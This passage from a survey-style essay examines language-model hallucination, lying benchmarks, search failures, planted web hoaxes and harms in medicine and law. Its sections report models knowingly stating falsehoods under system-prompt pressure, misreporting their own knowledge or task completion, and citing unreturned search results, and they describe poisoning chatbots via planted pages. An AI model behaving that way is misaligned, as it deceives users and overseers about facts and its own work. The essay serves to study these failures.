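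Kim, Brendel and Reizinger (2026), in *HALLMARK*, tested denial under more controlled conditions. They asked models whether references to scientific papers were genuine, and included some real papers newer than the models' training text. Most models wrongly flagged many of these recent papers as fake, and some also rejected many older ones. In the main test, where nearly all of the genuine papers dated from 2021 to 2023, the share wrongly flagged ranged from 5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 70% for DeepSeek-V3.2. Some models are therefore too ready to call any reference fake, and recent publication adds to the problem. When reminded of their cutoff, the models wrongly flagged fewer recent papers, mostly because they declined to judge them.

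## Whether a confident answer about something unknown is dishonest

People often say that a chatbot lied when it invented a fact or denied a real event. Whether the word fits depends on what lying requires and on what happens inside the model. Three cases help to separate the possibilities:

- A model writes a confident biography of Lukas Wenderhalm, the invented tennis player, much as the Bielik models did for nearly every invented athlete.
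- GPT-5 says that it doesn't know Intel's closing share price for January 2021, then picks the correct price, $55.51, from four options.
- A system prompt steers Claude Mythos 5.1 towards a conspiracy theory, and it writes that the moon landings were fake, although its reasoning recognises that this is false.

### Lying as contradicting one's own belief

Philosophers usually define a lie as a statement that the speaker believes to be false and wants the listener to accept as true. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) applied this definition to language models in *The MASK Benchmark*. A model lies when it states something different from what it believes and intends the reader to believe the statement. It makes an error when its belief is false. A model can therefore be honest and wrong, since honesty in this sense only requires its statements to match its beliefs.

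The definition requires some way of finding out what a model believes. Ren and colleagues leave open whether models have beliefs in the human sense. They count as a belief any answer that a model gives consistently when nothing in the prompt pushes it to lie. The test has 1,500 examples and works as follows:

1. A pressure prompt gives the model a reason to state something false, for example in a press statement.
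2. Neutral prompts ask about the same fact three times. If the fact has only two possible values, two more questions check related details.
3. Another language model reduces each reply to a definite answer or to none, and a program compares the results.

If the neutral answers conflict or show a lack of knowledge, the model has "no belief", and the example can't count as a lie. Ten leading models of early 2025 lied on between 26.6% (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) and 63.0% (Grok 2) of examples. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate (a correlation of 0.87) but less honest (−0.60). Larger models also answered more consistently, so they had more beliefs to contradict, which may explain part of the drop in honesty.

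By this test, the biography of Wenderhalm is not a lie. If the model says he was born in Graz one time and Linz the next, it has no belief about his birthplace. If it always says Graz, it has a false belief and has made an error. But the method guarantees this result, because MASK counts a consistent answer to a neutral question as the model's belief, and a plain question about Wenderhalm is already neutral. MASK therefore can't detect a lie unless someone has pressured the model.

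Under the rule about missing beliefs, a model can also make things up without lying. Suppose a model always replies to neutral questions that it knows of no player called Wenderhalm, but writes his biography when a tournament organiser wants one for a programme. Most people would call a person who did this dishonest, but under the rule the model can't lie about Wenderhalm's life because it has no belief about it. Yet according to *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025), one of the benchmark's six kinds of pressure tests whether a model will make up statistics.

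In the share-price case, the price is correct, so only the statement "I do not know this value" could be a lie. If GPT-5 consistently treats the price as unknown, it is mistaken about itself but not lying.

The moon landings are different, because the model answers correctly when nobody steers it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that Mythos 5.1 was less honest on 904 of MASK's public prompts than the Claude models released since Claude Mythos Preview. It denied the moon landings, wrote that aliens built the pyramids and made false claims about Denver's airport. The model identified the claims as false in its reasoning, but followed the system prompt because it judged them "low-harm". The harm may well be small, but a user who can't see the system prompt can't tell that the model has identified its own claims as false.

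A separate audit in the same document, with about 4,100 automated investigations, found Mythos 5.1 somewhat more honest than earlier models. For example, it less often claimed to have finished a task that it hadn't. Yet it also guesses more, declining fewer factual questions than Mythos 5 did, and gives in more readily to a system prompt. This is a good reason not to treat these behaviours as one trait.

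### A guess presented as knowledge

The blogger Scott Alexander considered calling invented answers lies and decided against it. In Astral Codex Ten's *Shameless Guesses, Not Hallucinations*, he compares a model to a student who doesn't know who invented the cotton gin. Writing "Thomas Edison", or even "John Smith", has a better chance of earning a point than a blank. Most students still leave the answer blank, because a tiny chance of a point isn't worth looking foolish. Alexander argues that a model has no such embarrassment, and that training rewards its correct guesses and doesn't punish wrong ones, so it learns to guess every time. He says developers later train some of this habit away.

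Alexander's original title was "Lies, Not Hallucinations". Friends objected that "John Smith" is the model's best guess, so it has no better answer to give. The Wenderhalm case therefore differs from the moon landings, where the model has a better answer but doesn't give it.

A reader corrected this account of training in the comments on Astral Codex Ten. During pretraining, a model gives a probability to every possible next token rather than committing to one. The penalty is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Wrong predictions are therefore penalized, and the model does best when its probabilities match how often each token follows. It may give "Smith" a probability of 1% after "my friend Mr.", which is a reasonable estimate. The bluff appears when the software picks one name from the list and prints it without the 1%. Alexander's argument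 fits post-training better, where, as Kalai and colleagues argue, tests reward guessing over admitting ignorance.

Another reader objected that the comparison excuses too much, because a doctor who bluffed like the student would be a quack, and a bluff in professional work is a lie. Alexander's answer to a related question partly supports this. He thinks beliefs and guesses differ only in degree of confidence, and that social rules govern how to phrase a statement and whether to make it at all. "He was born in Graz" breaks those rules if the speaker is 1% sure. The speaker may have chosen Graz sincerely, but the statement falsely implies that they know.

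Whether this is dishonest depends partly on how dishonesty is defined. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, treats calibration as part of honesty, and calibration includes not guessing when confidence is low. A confident biography of Wenderhalm fails that standard of honesty, though MASK would not count it as a lie. *Worth Reading* (2026), a reply to Alexander, calls such guesses "bullshit" and complains that the word "hallucination" makes it sound as if nobody is responsible for them.

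In the share price case, GPT-5 labelled as a guess an answer that it had probably remembered, at least roughly. A habit of bluffing would not produce this, because bluffing means presenting a guess as knowledge.

### Answering despite a signal of unfamiliarity

Several readers preferred the word "confabulation", which psychologists use for false memories that people report without realising they are false. One reader quoted a definition of it as "honest lying". The biography of Wenderhalm is a confabulation in this sense only if the model cannot detect that it is making things up.

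Alexander thinks it does have access, and mentions research in which features related to deception became active while a model hallucinated. Readers suggested that these features might track uncertainty instead. They also pointed out that brain activity can differ between true and false memories even when a person sincerely reports both as true, so an internal difference is not enough to show that the speaker is aware of it.

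The familiarity signal raises the same problem. If a model's activity marks Wenderhalm's name as unfamiliar and the model writes his biography anyway, the reply arguably misrepresents the model's own state. But a probe can detect a signal that the model never uses. In that case the reply seems more like a fault than dishonesty, as when a car's working fuel sensor isn't connected to its gauge. Three of the models that Brzezinka tested may not use the signal. Bielik 11B, PLLuM 12B and Qwen 3 14B all carried it, but none of them declined once in 1,600 answers.

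The main reply is Brzezinka's steering experiment, in which changing the signal in Gemma 4 12B made it refuse questions about famous athletes and invent biographies of unknown ones. Gemma's behaviour without steering also provides some evidence. It declined to answer about a few famous athletes, who tended to be those whose names looked less familiar in its activity (an AUROC of 0.955). But the same measure barely predicted which questions it declined about obscure and invented athletes (about 0.6).

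The claim that a confident answer misrepresents the model's state is therefore more plausible for Gemma than for Bielik. Even for Gemma, a false report about itself is not necessarily a lie, since the model might fail to express the signal without anything resembling an intention to mislead.

GPT-5's answer about Intel is in one way stronger evidence than a probe, because the model itself used the information to pick the price. Qian and colleagues give two similar examples, Chevron's share price in January 2006 and the yen's exchange rate in February 2024. GPT-5 was right too often for luck to explain about facts it denied knowing. Its denial is misleading about its knowledge, unless it remembers the price only roughly.

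### Wrong answers that another wording corrects

Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, avoid the question of intention and classify wrong answers by how a model responds to other versions of the question. These include paraphrases, different instructions and different settings for how the software picks words, but none of them adds a hint. If the model's original answer is wrong, the question gets one of three labels:

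- **Semantic illusion:** at least one version draws the correct answer.
- **Expressed uncertainty:** no version draws the correct answer, but at least one draws an admission of doubt.
- **Confabulation:** every version draws a confident wrong answer.

The term "semantic illusion" comes from a psychological experiment in which people were asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark. Many answered "two", although they knew that the ark was Noah's. Kim and colleagues count semantic illusions and confabulations as hallucinations, but they don't count expressions of uncertainty. Only 35% of the 91 hallucination papers they reviewed defined hallucination as a confident or plausible error.

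They tested Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B on factual questions, first with instructions that only asked for an answer and then with an added instruction that allowed "I don't know". The next table shows what share of the wrongly answered questions received each label.

| Label | Answer-only instructions | "I don't know" also allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic illusion | 62% | 64% |
| Confabulation | 36% | 4% |
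| Expressed uncertainty | 2% | 32% |

For most of the questions that looked like confabulations, the models could admit doubt once an instruction invited it. This is consistent with many confident errors being guesses forced by the instructions. It doesn't establish that the models recognised their ignorance, because a model that replied "I don't know" to everything when invited would produce the same shift. The labels can't be used to detect such a model, since a question answered correctly once is still labelled a semantic illusion however often the model later declines to answer it.

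All of these questions have real answers, so the scheme needs a change before it can cover Wenderhalm. No version of a question can produce his correct birthplace, so a semantic illusion is impossible. If the model admits ignorance in reply to one version, the scheme counts the question as expressed uncertainty rather than hallucination, even though a user who asked the original version received a false biography. For invented names, it would make more sense to treat abstention as the correct answer and label each reply separately.

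The scheme does not cover the share-price case, because the price is correct and the labels apply only to wrong answers. The moon-landing case is a different problem for the scheme, because a model that denies the landings under one prompt and confirms them under another has the same pattern of answers as a model with a semantic illusion. MASK's prompts, however, give the model a reason to state the falsehood, while a paraphrase does not. Mythos 5.1's written reasoning is enough to tell the two apart in this case, but many wrong answers come with no such record.

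### What would tell the explanations apart

One useful test would remove the model's reason to misreport. When Ren and colleagues took GPT-4o out of its role and asked whether it had lied, its replies matched the benchmark's labels in 83.6% of cases. Researchers could similarly ask a model whether it had known or guessed each fact in a biography. If it reliably admitted guessing about invented players but stood by its true answers about real ones, that would be evidence that it can tell when it doesn't know something. The early result from Gemma 2 is discouraging, since it tended to say it was sure even about unknown names.

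Brzezinka suggests testing the familiarity signal by changing it only at the end of the question, on names that were not used to find it. If small, natural changes there determined whether the model declined to answer, the model would be using the signal. In the share-price case, a test could ask for the price without options and reward the model for saying accurately whether it knows it. If GPT-5 then said it knew most of the facts it can give, its earlier denials would look like a trained habit of modesty.

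The answers matter because each cause needs a different remedy:

| Cause of the false reply | Evidence for it | Suitable remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The model never learned the fact | No wording draws a correct answer | Search, or training on the fact |
| It learned the fact but uses it unreliably | Some wordings draw a correct answer | Rephrasing, or comparing several answers |
| It has learned to bluff | It admits doubt when a wrong answer has a cost | Scoring that penalises wrong answers |
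| A familiarity signal has no effect on its reply | Natural changes to the signal don't alter the reply | A separate check before it answers |
| It states what it recognises as false | It answers correctly when nobody steers it | Training for honesty under pressure |

Some results support matching the remedy to the cause. Kim and colleagues found that methods that estimate uncertainty corrected about 30% of the semantic illusions they flagged but only 4% of the confabulations. Methods that supplied outside knowledge corrected about 20% of confabulations. For lying, Ren and colleagues found that telling two Llama 2 models to be honest raised their honesty by 12.2 and 8.8 percentage points. Such an instruction can bring out an answer the model already has, but it can't supply facts the model never learned.

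Rewarding a model for admitting ignorance might stop it from inventing a career for Wenderhalm, but the same reward could make GPT-5 even more likely to deny knowing share prices that it can give correctly.

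## What looking things up fixes and what it does not

Search is the obvious remedy when a model has never learned a fact. With a search tool, a model can look up who won the 2026 US Open final. It can also check whether anyone has ever written about Lukas Wenderhalm, the invented tennis player. An answer with search takes four steps, and each can go wrong when the thing in question doesn't exist:

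1. The system decides whether to search. If it decides not to, the model may invent a birthplace from memory.
2. It writes a query. A query for "Wenderhalm birthplace" still assumes that he exists, and a query with a "corrected" spelling may find a different player.
3. It reads what comes back, which is often a list of pages about other tennis players.
4. It judges whether the pages answer the question. To do this well, the model has to notice that none of them mentions Wenderhalm.

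The first step fails even in commercial products, as when ChatGPT denied the capture of Nicolás Maduro. CJR explains that searching takes time and computing power, so an automated system decides which questions need it, and companies don't disclose how. A Perplexity spokesperson told Wired that its system had flagged the Maduro question as "likely fraud" and so used less computing power on it. Wired described the outdated answers as expected behaviour, but CJR calls them a product defect because the companies advertise search as the way their chatbots keep up with the news.

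### What search adds

An empty search is useful evidence. Suppose that a search finds pages about 98% of real medical terms and wrongly seems to find something for 5% of invented ones. If a term has an even chance of being real, an empty search lowers that chance to

0.02 / (0.02 + 0.95) ≈ 2%.

If the search finds pages about only half of the real members of a group, such as players at the 1896 Olympics, the chance that a name with no results is real falls only to 0.50 / (0.50 + 0.95), or about 34%.

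Jung and Gonen noticed that current versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini search before answering, and that this often helps the models decline questions about invented terms. The researchers did not measure the effect, and they describe three limits. A search for a rare real term may return a few matches, but the model may still invent details because it learned so little about the term. In languages other than English, a search may find too little about real things, so the model declines when it shouldn't. Privacy, safety or a lack of resources can also rule out searching, often in high-stakes fields such as health and national security.

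Models need search to answer questions about recent events. *LiveNewsBench* (Zhang, McKeown and Muresan, 2026) consists of questions about news from after the models' training, each of which needs information from several articles. Accuracy ranged from about 10% to 90%, depending on the model, the software that ran its searches and the number of searches it could make. All the questions have answers, so the test doesn't show whether search helps a model decline to answer questions that have none.

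Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, tested this by giving nine models 1,188 questions with and without search. Half of the questions have no good answer, and the other half are similar but answerable. Search raised accuracy on the answerable questions from about 55% to 69%, but on average it made the models less likely to abstain on the others. The last two columns of the next table, calculated from the published results, leave out Hermes 3 3B, a small model that changed far more than the rest.

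| Why the question has no good answer | Abstains without search | Abstains with search | Without search, eight models | With search, eight models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody knows the answer | 65.0% | 60.4% | 63.1% | 63.5% |
| False premise | 69.6% | 60.7% | 67.8% | 64.1% |
| Missing context | 27.7% | 22.0% | 27.1% | 23.2% |

Hermes accounts for more than half of the drop on questions with false premises and all of the drop on questions with unknown answers. Search did little harm to the other eight models, but it didn't help them decline to answer either. The questions with false premises are mostly about real things, such as how many eggs tigers lay, so the results could differ for invented names.

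How often models abstained depended heavily on what a search returned. Xie and colleagues had a language model sort the documents into those that seemed to support an answer and those that suggested there was none. Models abstained on 16% to 20% of the unanswerable questions when a search found only the first kind, and on 89% to 99% when it found only the second. This may be partly because questions with published corrections are easier to recognise as flawed. Only 13% to 22% of the documents suggested there was no answer, since people mostly write about what they know and don't publish pages saying that an invented person does not exist.

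When the team added artificial documents of the second kind to the collection, abstention rose only from 50.2% to 53.8%. Telling the models that they could decline worked better, raising abstention to 60.2% and lowering accuracy on answerable questions by only 1.5 points.

### Search tools that never come back empty

Many search tools return their best matches even when those matches are poor. Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran (2026), in *Search Engines Never Say No*, studied what happens when a tool reports failure instead. For each of 557 questions, they removed every passage containing the answer from a collection of 21 million Wikipedia passages. The ordinary search tool still returned its top passages, and 65% of the resulting wrong answers copied words from one of them.

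The team then had the tool return a short message saying that it had found no reliable results and that the collection might not contain the information. In a separate condition, they kept the ordinary tool and told the model in the system prompt to answer "unknown" if it lacked evidence. The next table shows how often models abstained, averaged over two sets of questions.

| Model | Ordinary tool | Instruction in system prompt | Tool reports no results |
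|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 14% | 19% | 94% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 31% | 42% | 100% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 28% | 36% | 57% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 2% | 14% | 3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1% | 21% | 4% |
| Search-R1 | 0% | not tested | 1% |

The message worked very well for the Qwen models and fairly well for Haiku. Haiku's abstention rate rose to 81% when the message also included a suggestion to try another query or answer "unknown". A low-confidence warning above the usual passages had almost no effect.

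Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 mostly answered from memory, and they were right on 39% of the questions. Answering from memory was often reasonable here, because the questions were about real things and only the passages were missing. An answer from memory can't be right for an invented name, and the experiment doesn't show whether these two models would then give more weight to the tool's message.

Search-R1, a small open model trained to search, behaved worse. In 72% of its wrong answers after such messages, its reasoning referred to a finding that no search had returned. Its training rewarded only answers that matched the correct one. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) describes this kind of reward as the main way developers train leading search agents. Such a reward gives the agents the same incentive to guess that Kalai and colleagues found in ordinary tests.

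In practice, a tool's failures are hard to detect automatically. Chandradevan and colleagues tried a simple detector based on how well the passages matched the query, tuned to block at most 5% of answerable questions. It caught 16% of the failures in one set of questions and 37% in the other. A language model used as a judge caught 61% and 71%, but it also blocked 28% and 36% of the answerable questions. Invented names may be easier to handle, because a tool could report that the exact name appears on none of the pages. That check would catch Wenderhalm, but it would also flag a real player whose name the user had misspelled.

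### When the documents do not support an answer

Even with a good search, the model has to judge what it found. *RefusalBench* (Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) tested this step alone by giving models a question and documents. The team began with 100 questions that leading models could answer from a single passage. Language models then used 176 written recipes to introduce flaws into the question or passage, and the team kept only the versions that four models all approved. If the flaw was mild, the model being tested should still answer; otherwise, it should refuse and choose the right reason from a list. This produced 1,600 tests, and the same method produced 1,506 harder ones with several documents each.

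No model did well with both a single passage and several documents. Claude 4 Sonnet did best with a single passage, refusing for the right reason in 73.0% of the cases that called for refusal. With several documents, it did so in only 36.1% of such cases, and the best model, DeepSeek-R1, did so in 47.4%.

These scores understate the models' caution because refusing for the wrong reason counts as a failure. The next table shows how often, on average across models, a model answered when it should have refused, which is what users mainly need to know.

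| Flaw | Answered anyway, one passage | Answered anyway, several documents |
|---|---|---|
| Two possible meanings | 50.1% | 32.4% |
| Contradictory facts | 12.3% | 44.2% |
| Missing information | 11.5% | 56.9% |
| False premise | 4.3% | 11.9% |
| Wrong level of detail | 5.7% | 52.8% |
| Request for an opinion or prediction | 9.5% | 33.3% |

The models handled false premises best, but the documents in those tests contradict the premise. A search for Wenderhalm would return pages that don't mention him, which is closer to missing information. When given several documents, models answered more than half of the questions whose answers were missing from them. *From Intent to Evidence* (2026) proposes a similar test for research agents, which have to fill in a table from company reports, some of which omit the needed figure. An agent may fill the gap with a plausible number.

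Refusing more often is not enough. When given one passage, GPT-4o answered only 4.3% of the questions it should have refused, but it also refused more than 60% of those it should have answered. Allowing Claude 4 Sonnet up to 4,096 extra tokens for reasoning improved its refusals by less than one point. The study used models from 2025 or earlier and artificial flaws. A person who checked 180 tests from each set did approve 93.1% of the single-passage tests and 88.3% of the others. The prompt also offered refusal as an option, which ordinary users rarely do.

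### A disease that researchers invented

All of these tests rely on the web containing nothing about an invented name. Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden, deliberately put information about an invented disease on the web. She explains in the Scientific American interview *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably* that she wanted to show students how information travels from the web into language models. Her team named the disease "bixonimania" and described it as sore eyes and discoloured eyelids caused by blue light from screens. They consulted doctors and patients beforehand to limit harm.

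In early 2024 they published two blog posts on Medium, followed by two papers on a preprint server, a site for research that nobody has yet reviewed. Osmanovic Thunström expected a university and a named researcher to look credible, so she invented both, but she also left obvious clues:

- The lead author's name, Lazljiv Izgubljenovic, translates roughly as "lying loser".
- The university and its city do not exist.
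- One paper states that "This entire paper is made up".
- The acknowledgements thank colleagues on the Starship Enterprise, and the funders include the Sideshow Bob Foundation.

Chatbots were describing the disease as real within weeks. Smithsonian magazine reports that in April 2024, Microsoft's Copilot called it "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", and Google's Gemini attributed it to too much blue light. According to NDTV, Perplexity gave its prevalence as one person in 90,000. Some of these replies answered direct questions about bixonimania, but others came after users had only described symptoms. Osmanovic Thunström says the chatbots first suggested ordinary causes such as allergies, and suggested bixonimania only after she had ruled those out and mentioned screens.

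A model is very unlikely to produce this name from a list of symptoms unless it has read the name somewhere. The blue light also matches the planted texts. A confident answer to a direct question would prove little by itself, since models explain many invented diseases that nobody has written about. Osmanovic Thunström had intended the texts to end up in training data, but developers rarely train and release a new model within weeks, so at least some of the chatbots probably found the pages by searching.

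People also repeated false information about the disease. *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis* (Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra, 2024), a study of 250 patients with dark skin around the eyes, cited one of the fake papers. It was published in Cureus, a peer-reviewed journal. Osmanovic Thunström believes the citation made the disease look more credible to chatbots. The journal withdrew the study in March 2026. Its notice, *Retraction* (Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra, 2026), gives the reason as three irrelevant references, including one to a fictitious disease, and records that the authors disagree.

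The preprint server has removed both papers, and after Nature reported the experiment in April 2026, several chatbots began to give correct answers. A search for the name now finds articles about the hoax, so the correct answers don't necessarily mean that developers fixed anything. Similarly, after Full Fact, a British fact-checking organisation, published corrections of a fake Ryanair picture and a miscaptioned political video, every chatbot it had caught repeating those errors got them right. But when Grok corrected a different error, it introduced a new one by denying that Zohran Mamdani was mayor of New York. Corrections of this kind fix one claim at a time, so chatbots can still present another invented disease as real.

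### Why planted pages are a security problem

A chatbot is much easier to mislead about an invented name than about a well-known one. A fake page about asthma competes with a vast number of real ones, whereas a few pages about bixonimania were all the web had on the subject. In Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, the reporter Thomas Germain describes an article on his own website that ranked him first among technology journalists at eating hot dogs. Within 24 hours, Google and ChatGPT were repeating it. Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* points out that hardly anyone searches for that topic, so a single page can easily dominate the results.

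In *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks* (2026), AI agents searched a simulated web that returned ten documents at a time. When all ten were fabricated, the agents accepted the false claim about 99% of the time. This fits Lai and Huang's results for events after a model's cutoff.

An attacker can therefore mislead a model without having access to it, by choosing a name that nobody else has used, publishing a few pages about it and getting people to ask. Someone selling a worthless remedy could invent a disease for it to treat, much as attackers register software names that models tend to make up. Osmanovic Thunström warns that others may already be using her method maliciously. Propaganda sites can exploit search in a similar way. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) describes a report in which NewsGuard, a company that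 rates news sources, found that chatbots with web search had become more likely to repeat falsehoods during breaking news. Some confused established publications with Russian imitations.

Planted pages can also defeat a familiarity check. If they appear often enough in a model's training text, the invented name will start to register as familiar, and a system that searches only when a name is unfamiliar may not search at all. If it does search, it may find the same pages, so both safeguards can fail together. Ten pages derived from one source are no better evidence than one. A careful reader of the bixonimania papers would have noticed the sentence admitting that they were made up, but a real attacker would leave it out.

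## What these failures do in medicine, law and software

Users sometimes ask about things that don't exist without realizing it. A patient may misread the name of a drug, a law clerk may copy a citation from a faulty brief, or a programmer may half remember a package's name. The model's mistake in these cases is to accept the false name. A model can also invent a name itself, for example when a lawyer asks for cases that support an argument. Testers can measure how often a model accepts false names by putting made-up ones in their questions. To measure how often it invents names unprompted, they have to check every name in its replies to ordinary requests.

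The damage a false answer does depends largely on who or what receives it next. A pharmacist, an opposing lawyer or software may catch the error, but a patient at home often can't.

### Invented terms in patients' notes

When a doctor gives a model a whole case to assess, the model also receives any false term in the notes. Mount Sinai's *AI Chatbots Can Run With Medical Misinformation* describes an experiment that imitated this situation. Omar and colleagues, working with the New York health system, wrote fictional patient cases that each contained one made-up disease, symptom or test, and gave them to leading chatbots. They then repeated the experiment with a one-line warning that some of the information might be inaccurate.

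HealthDay's *AI Chatbots Easily Misled By Fake Medical Info* (2025) reports hallucination rates of 50% to 82% without the warning, across 300 cases and six chatbots. One chatbot described the invented "Casper-Lew Syndrome" as a rare neurological condition with fever, neck stiffness and headaches. In a real patient, those symptoms can be signs of meningitis, so a doctor who accepted the false label might miss an emergency. The patients were fictional, so the experiment shows only how harm could arise.

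The warning told the models to use only clinically validated information and to admit uncertainty instead of speculating. The next table shows its effect. The average comes from EMARKETER's *Most GenAI chatbots are vulnerable to hallucinations*, and the last row from a follow-up by Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (2025), *New Model, Old Risks?*

| Model | No warning | With warning |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the six chatbots | 66% | 44% |
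| GPT-4o, the best of the six | about 50% | under 25% |
| GPT-5, in the follow-up | 65% | 7.67% |

GPT-4o's rate in the follow-up was 53%, so GPT-5 did worse than the older model until the researchers added a warning, after which it did very well. The warning may have led GPT-5 to express doubts it could already express, as prompts to admit ignorance did with the open models in SyntHal. All of these models are more than a year old, and the results may not hold for current ones.

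All 300 cases in the original experiment contained a made-up detail, so the results don't show whether the warning also made models doubt real but rare diseases. HealthDay advises people to avoid made-up terms in their questions, but someone who misreads a doctor's handwriting doesn't know the term is made up.

False statements about real things cause similar trouble. Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?* describes a 2026 study that tested nine models on more than a million prompts. Some prompts contained real hospital discharge notes with one fabricated recommendation. One such recommendation was that patients with bleeding from an inflamed oesophagus drink cold milk, and several models accepted it. The recommendation contained only familiar terms, so a check for unfamiliar names would not have caught it.

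### Medicines that do not exist

Drug names are easy to get wrong because one medicine often has several brand names and many names sound alike. *Drug or Pokémon?* (Henry, Smith and colleagues, 2026) treats a model's ability to recognise fabricated medications as a medication safety issue.

Drug names can mislead a model. Many generic names contain a part that marks the type of drug, such as the ending "-olol" for beta blockers, which slow the heart. *What's in a Name?* (2026) examines whether models rely on these parts as a shortcut. In one prompt, a model must identify an invented drug by choosing among a definition that fits the name, two distracting definitions and "non-existent drug".

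Two annotators checked 70 replies that had treated invented drugs as real, to see where the false details came from. In 22 replies, every claim was true of some real drug. Another 33 mixed such claims with fabricated ones, and only 15 contained nothing the annotators could trace to a real drug. The models commonly treated the invented name as another name for a real drug and gave that drug's properties. This probably makes the error harder to notice, because a doctor who recognises the details may take the name for an unfamiliar brand.

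Models also make up drug information that nobody planted. *RxScribe Bench* (2026) has four recent models read prescriptions from Indian outpatient clinics and fill in each medicine's generic name. The prescriptions never show that name, so the models have to answer from what they have learned. Over about 600 readings per model, fabrications about medicines ranged from 446 for Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 to 600 for GPT-5.6, or roughly one per reading. The models more often invented the active ingredient of a medicine that was on the prescription than a whole medicine.

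People photograph prescriptions to find out what they are taking, so this failure could realistically reach a patient. Unlike a pharmacist who knows the brand, a patient relying on the reply to avoid an allergy or a double dose could not correct the wrong ingredient.

### How many false medical answers would matter

An untraceable reference and a recommendation for a nonexistent treatment both count as hallucinations, but they don't carry the same risk. Allaf and Ozcan (2026), in *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean*, separated the two in orthodontics. They asked five models 100 questions each, without search. Twenty questions were about something invented, 25 were realistic clinical questions with an invented detail, such as a nonexistent type of brace listed among real ones, and 55 contained nothing invented.

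They then sorted the errors by what a clinician who believed them might do. A reply can appear in more than one row of the next table.

| Type of error | Share of the 500 replies |
|---|---|
| Any hallucination, counting every unverified reference | 89.8% |
| Any hallucination, counting only references that a completed search could not find | 74.2% |
| Could hinder checking, such as an untraceable reference | 84.0% |
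| Could waste money or time, such as an invented appliance | 19.6% |
| Could change treatment, such as an invented protocol | 13.0% |

Errors in references account for most of the overall hallucination rate. The ranking of the models also depends on which type of error is counted. Depending on the model, 73% to 100% of replies contained some hallucination, but only 10% to 16% contained one that could change treatment, and no two models differed significantly on that second measure. A hospital that chose the model with the lowest overall rate might therefore get more accurate references but not safer advice.

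The 13% figure also has limits. Under the coding rules, errors that could change treatment come almost entirely from the 225 replies to questions with an invented element. If all 65 replies with such errors were among them, the rate for those questions would be 29%. The rules also excluded any confident description of an invented protocol if the reply contained even one hedging phrase, so the count may be too low. Allaf and Ozcan chose the categories themselves and describe them as exploratory.

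Clinicians also report encountering the problem outside the laboratory. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *Medical Hallucination in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare*, surveyed 70 healthcare professionals and researchers about their experience with these models, and clinicians in several countries reported incidents. But the team defines a medical hallucination as any misleading medical content from a model, so the reports don't show how many incidents involved things that don't exist. A survey of 70 people also can't establish how common the errors are.

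None of these studies tracked what happened to patients. Even for the planted disease bixonimania, the clearest recorded damage was a citation in a medical journal.

### Invented cases in court

The evidence of harm is much better in law, because opponents and judges have reason to look up every case a lawyer cites, and judges publish what they find. In 2023, a federal judge in Manhattan sanctioned two lawyers for a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had made up. The judge remarked that "a fake opinion is not 'existing law'" (quoted in Hicks, 2026, *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*).

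Lawyers who cite cases invented by a language model have usually asked it for support for an argument. The court records therefore mostly document cases that models made up without being asked about them. Tests that put a made-up name in the question don't measure this kind of invention.

*Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) profiles Damien Charlotin, who keeps a public database of such decisions. The database listed 2,184 cases on October 12, 2026, including 1,492 in the United States, according to the legal AI company Vaquill. Most involve people who represent themselves, as Hicks notes, often because they can't get a lawyer. They are also the people least able to check a citation. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) reports that a separate British tracker reached 100 cases in October 2026, though that count includes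 suspected cases.

These counts don't show how often models invent cases. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* generally includes a decision only if the court found or implied that a party had relied on hallucinated material, though it has some rulings in which AI use was only alleged. It leaves out false citations that nobody noticed or that the judge didn't mention. Nobody knows how many filings involved AI, so the counts can't be turned into a rate. The total could rise even if models improved, because more people are using them. Hicks cites a survey in which 96% of law firms' summer associates used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier.

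The documented harms are mostly lost money, wasted time and damaged reputations. AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) describes a judge who fined a lawyer $1,000 and ordered him to take a three-hour course, but granted part of his motion. Charlotin told AFP that some lawyers win despite the false citations because they are right on the merits. A New York judge warned that the errors waste the other side's money and the court's time, and may harm the reputation of judges whose names appear on fake opinions.

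### When a user brings the false case

Accepting a false premise can also cause problems in law. A person may read about a fake case in an opponent's brief and ask a model what the court decided. *Large Legal Fictions* (Dahl et al., 2024), an early study of models' answers about real US federal court cases, tested something similar. Some of its questions assumed something false, such as that a judge had dissented, and the models often accepted it. Across the study's questions, even the best model hallucinated at least 58% of the time. Those models are now several generations old, so the figure is out of date, but the design is still useful because it puts the error in the user's question.

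Retrieval from legal databases reduces hallucinations but does not eliminate them. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Magesh and colleagues in which legal research tools with retrieval hallucinated 17% to 33% of the time. The library also discusses how legal databases should represent invented authorities. When a judge quotes a fake case to reject it, the case's name appears in a genuine opinion, and a careless researcher could take that as a sign that the case exists.

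People can also use AI in legal research without meaning to. In November 2026, the Guardian reported that a senior British prosecutor had cited a nonexistent case in the High Court. The blog post *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (2026) quotes the newspaper as saying it understands that the reference came from an AI response during an internet search. Two judges called the explanation for the error "unsatisfactory".

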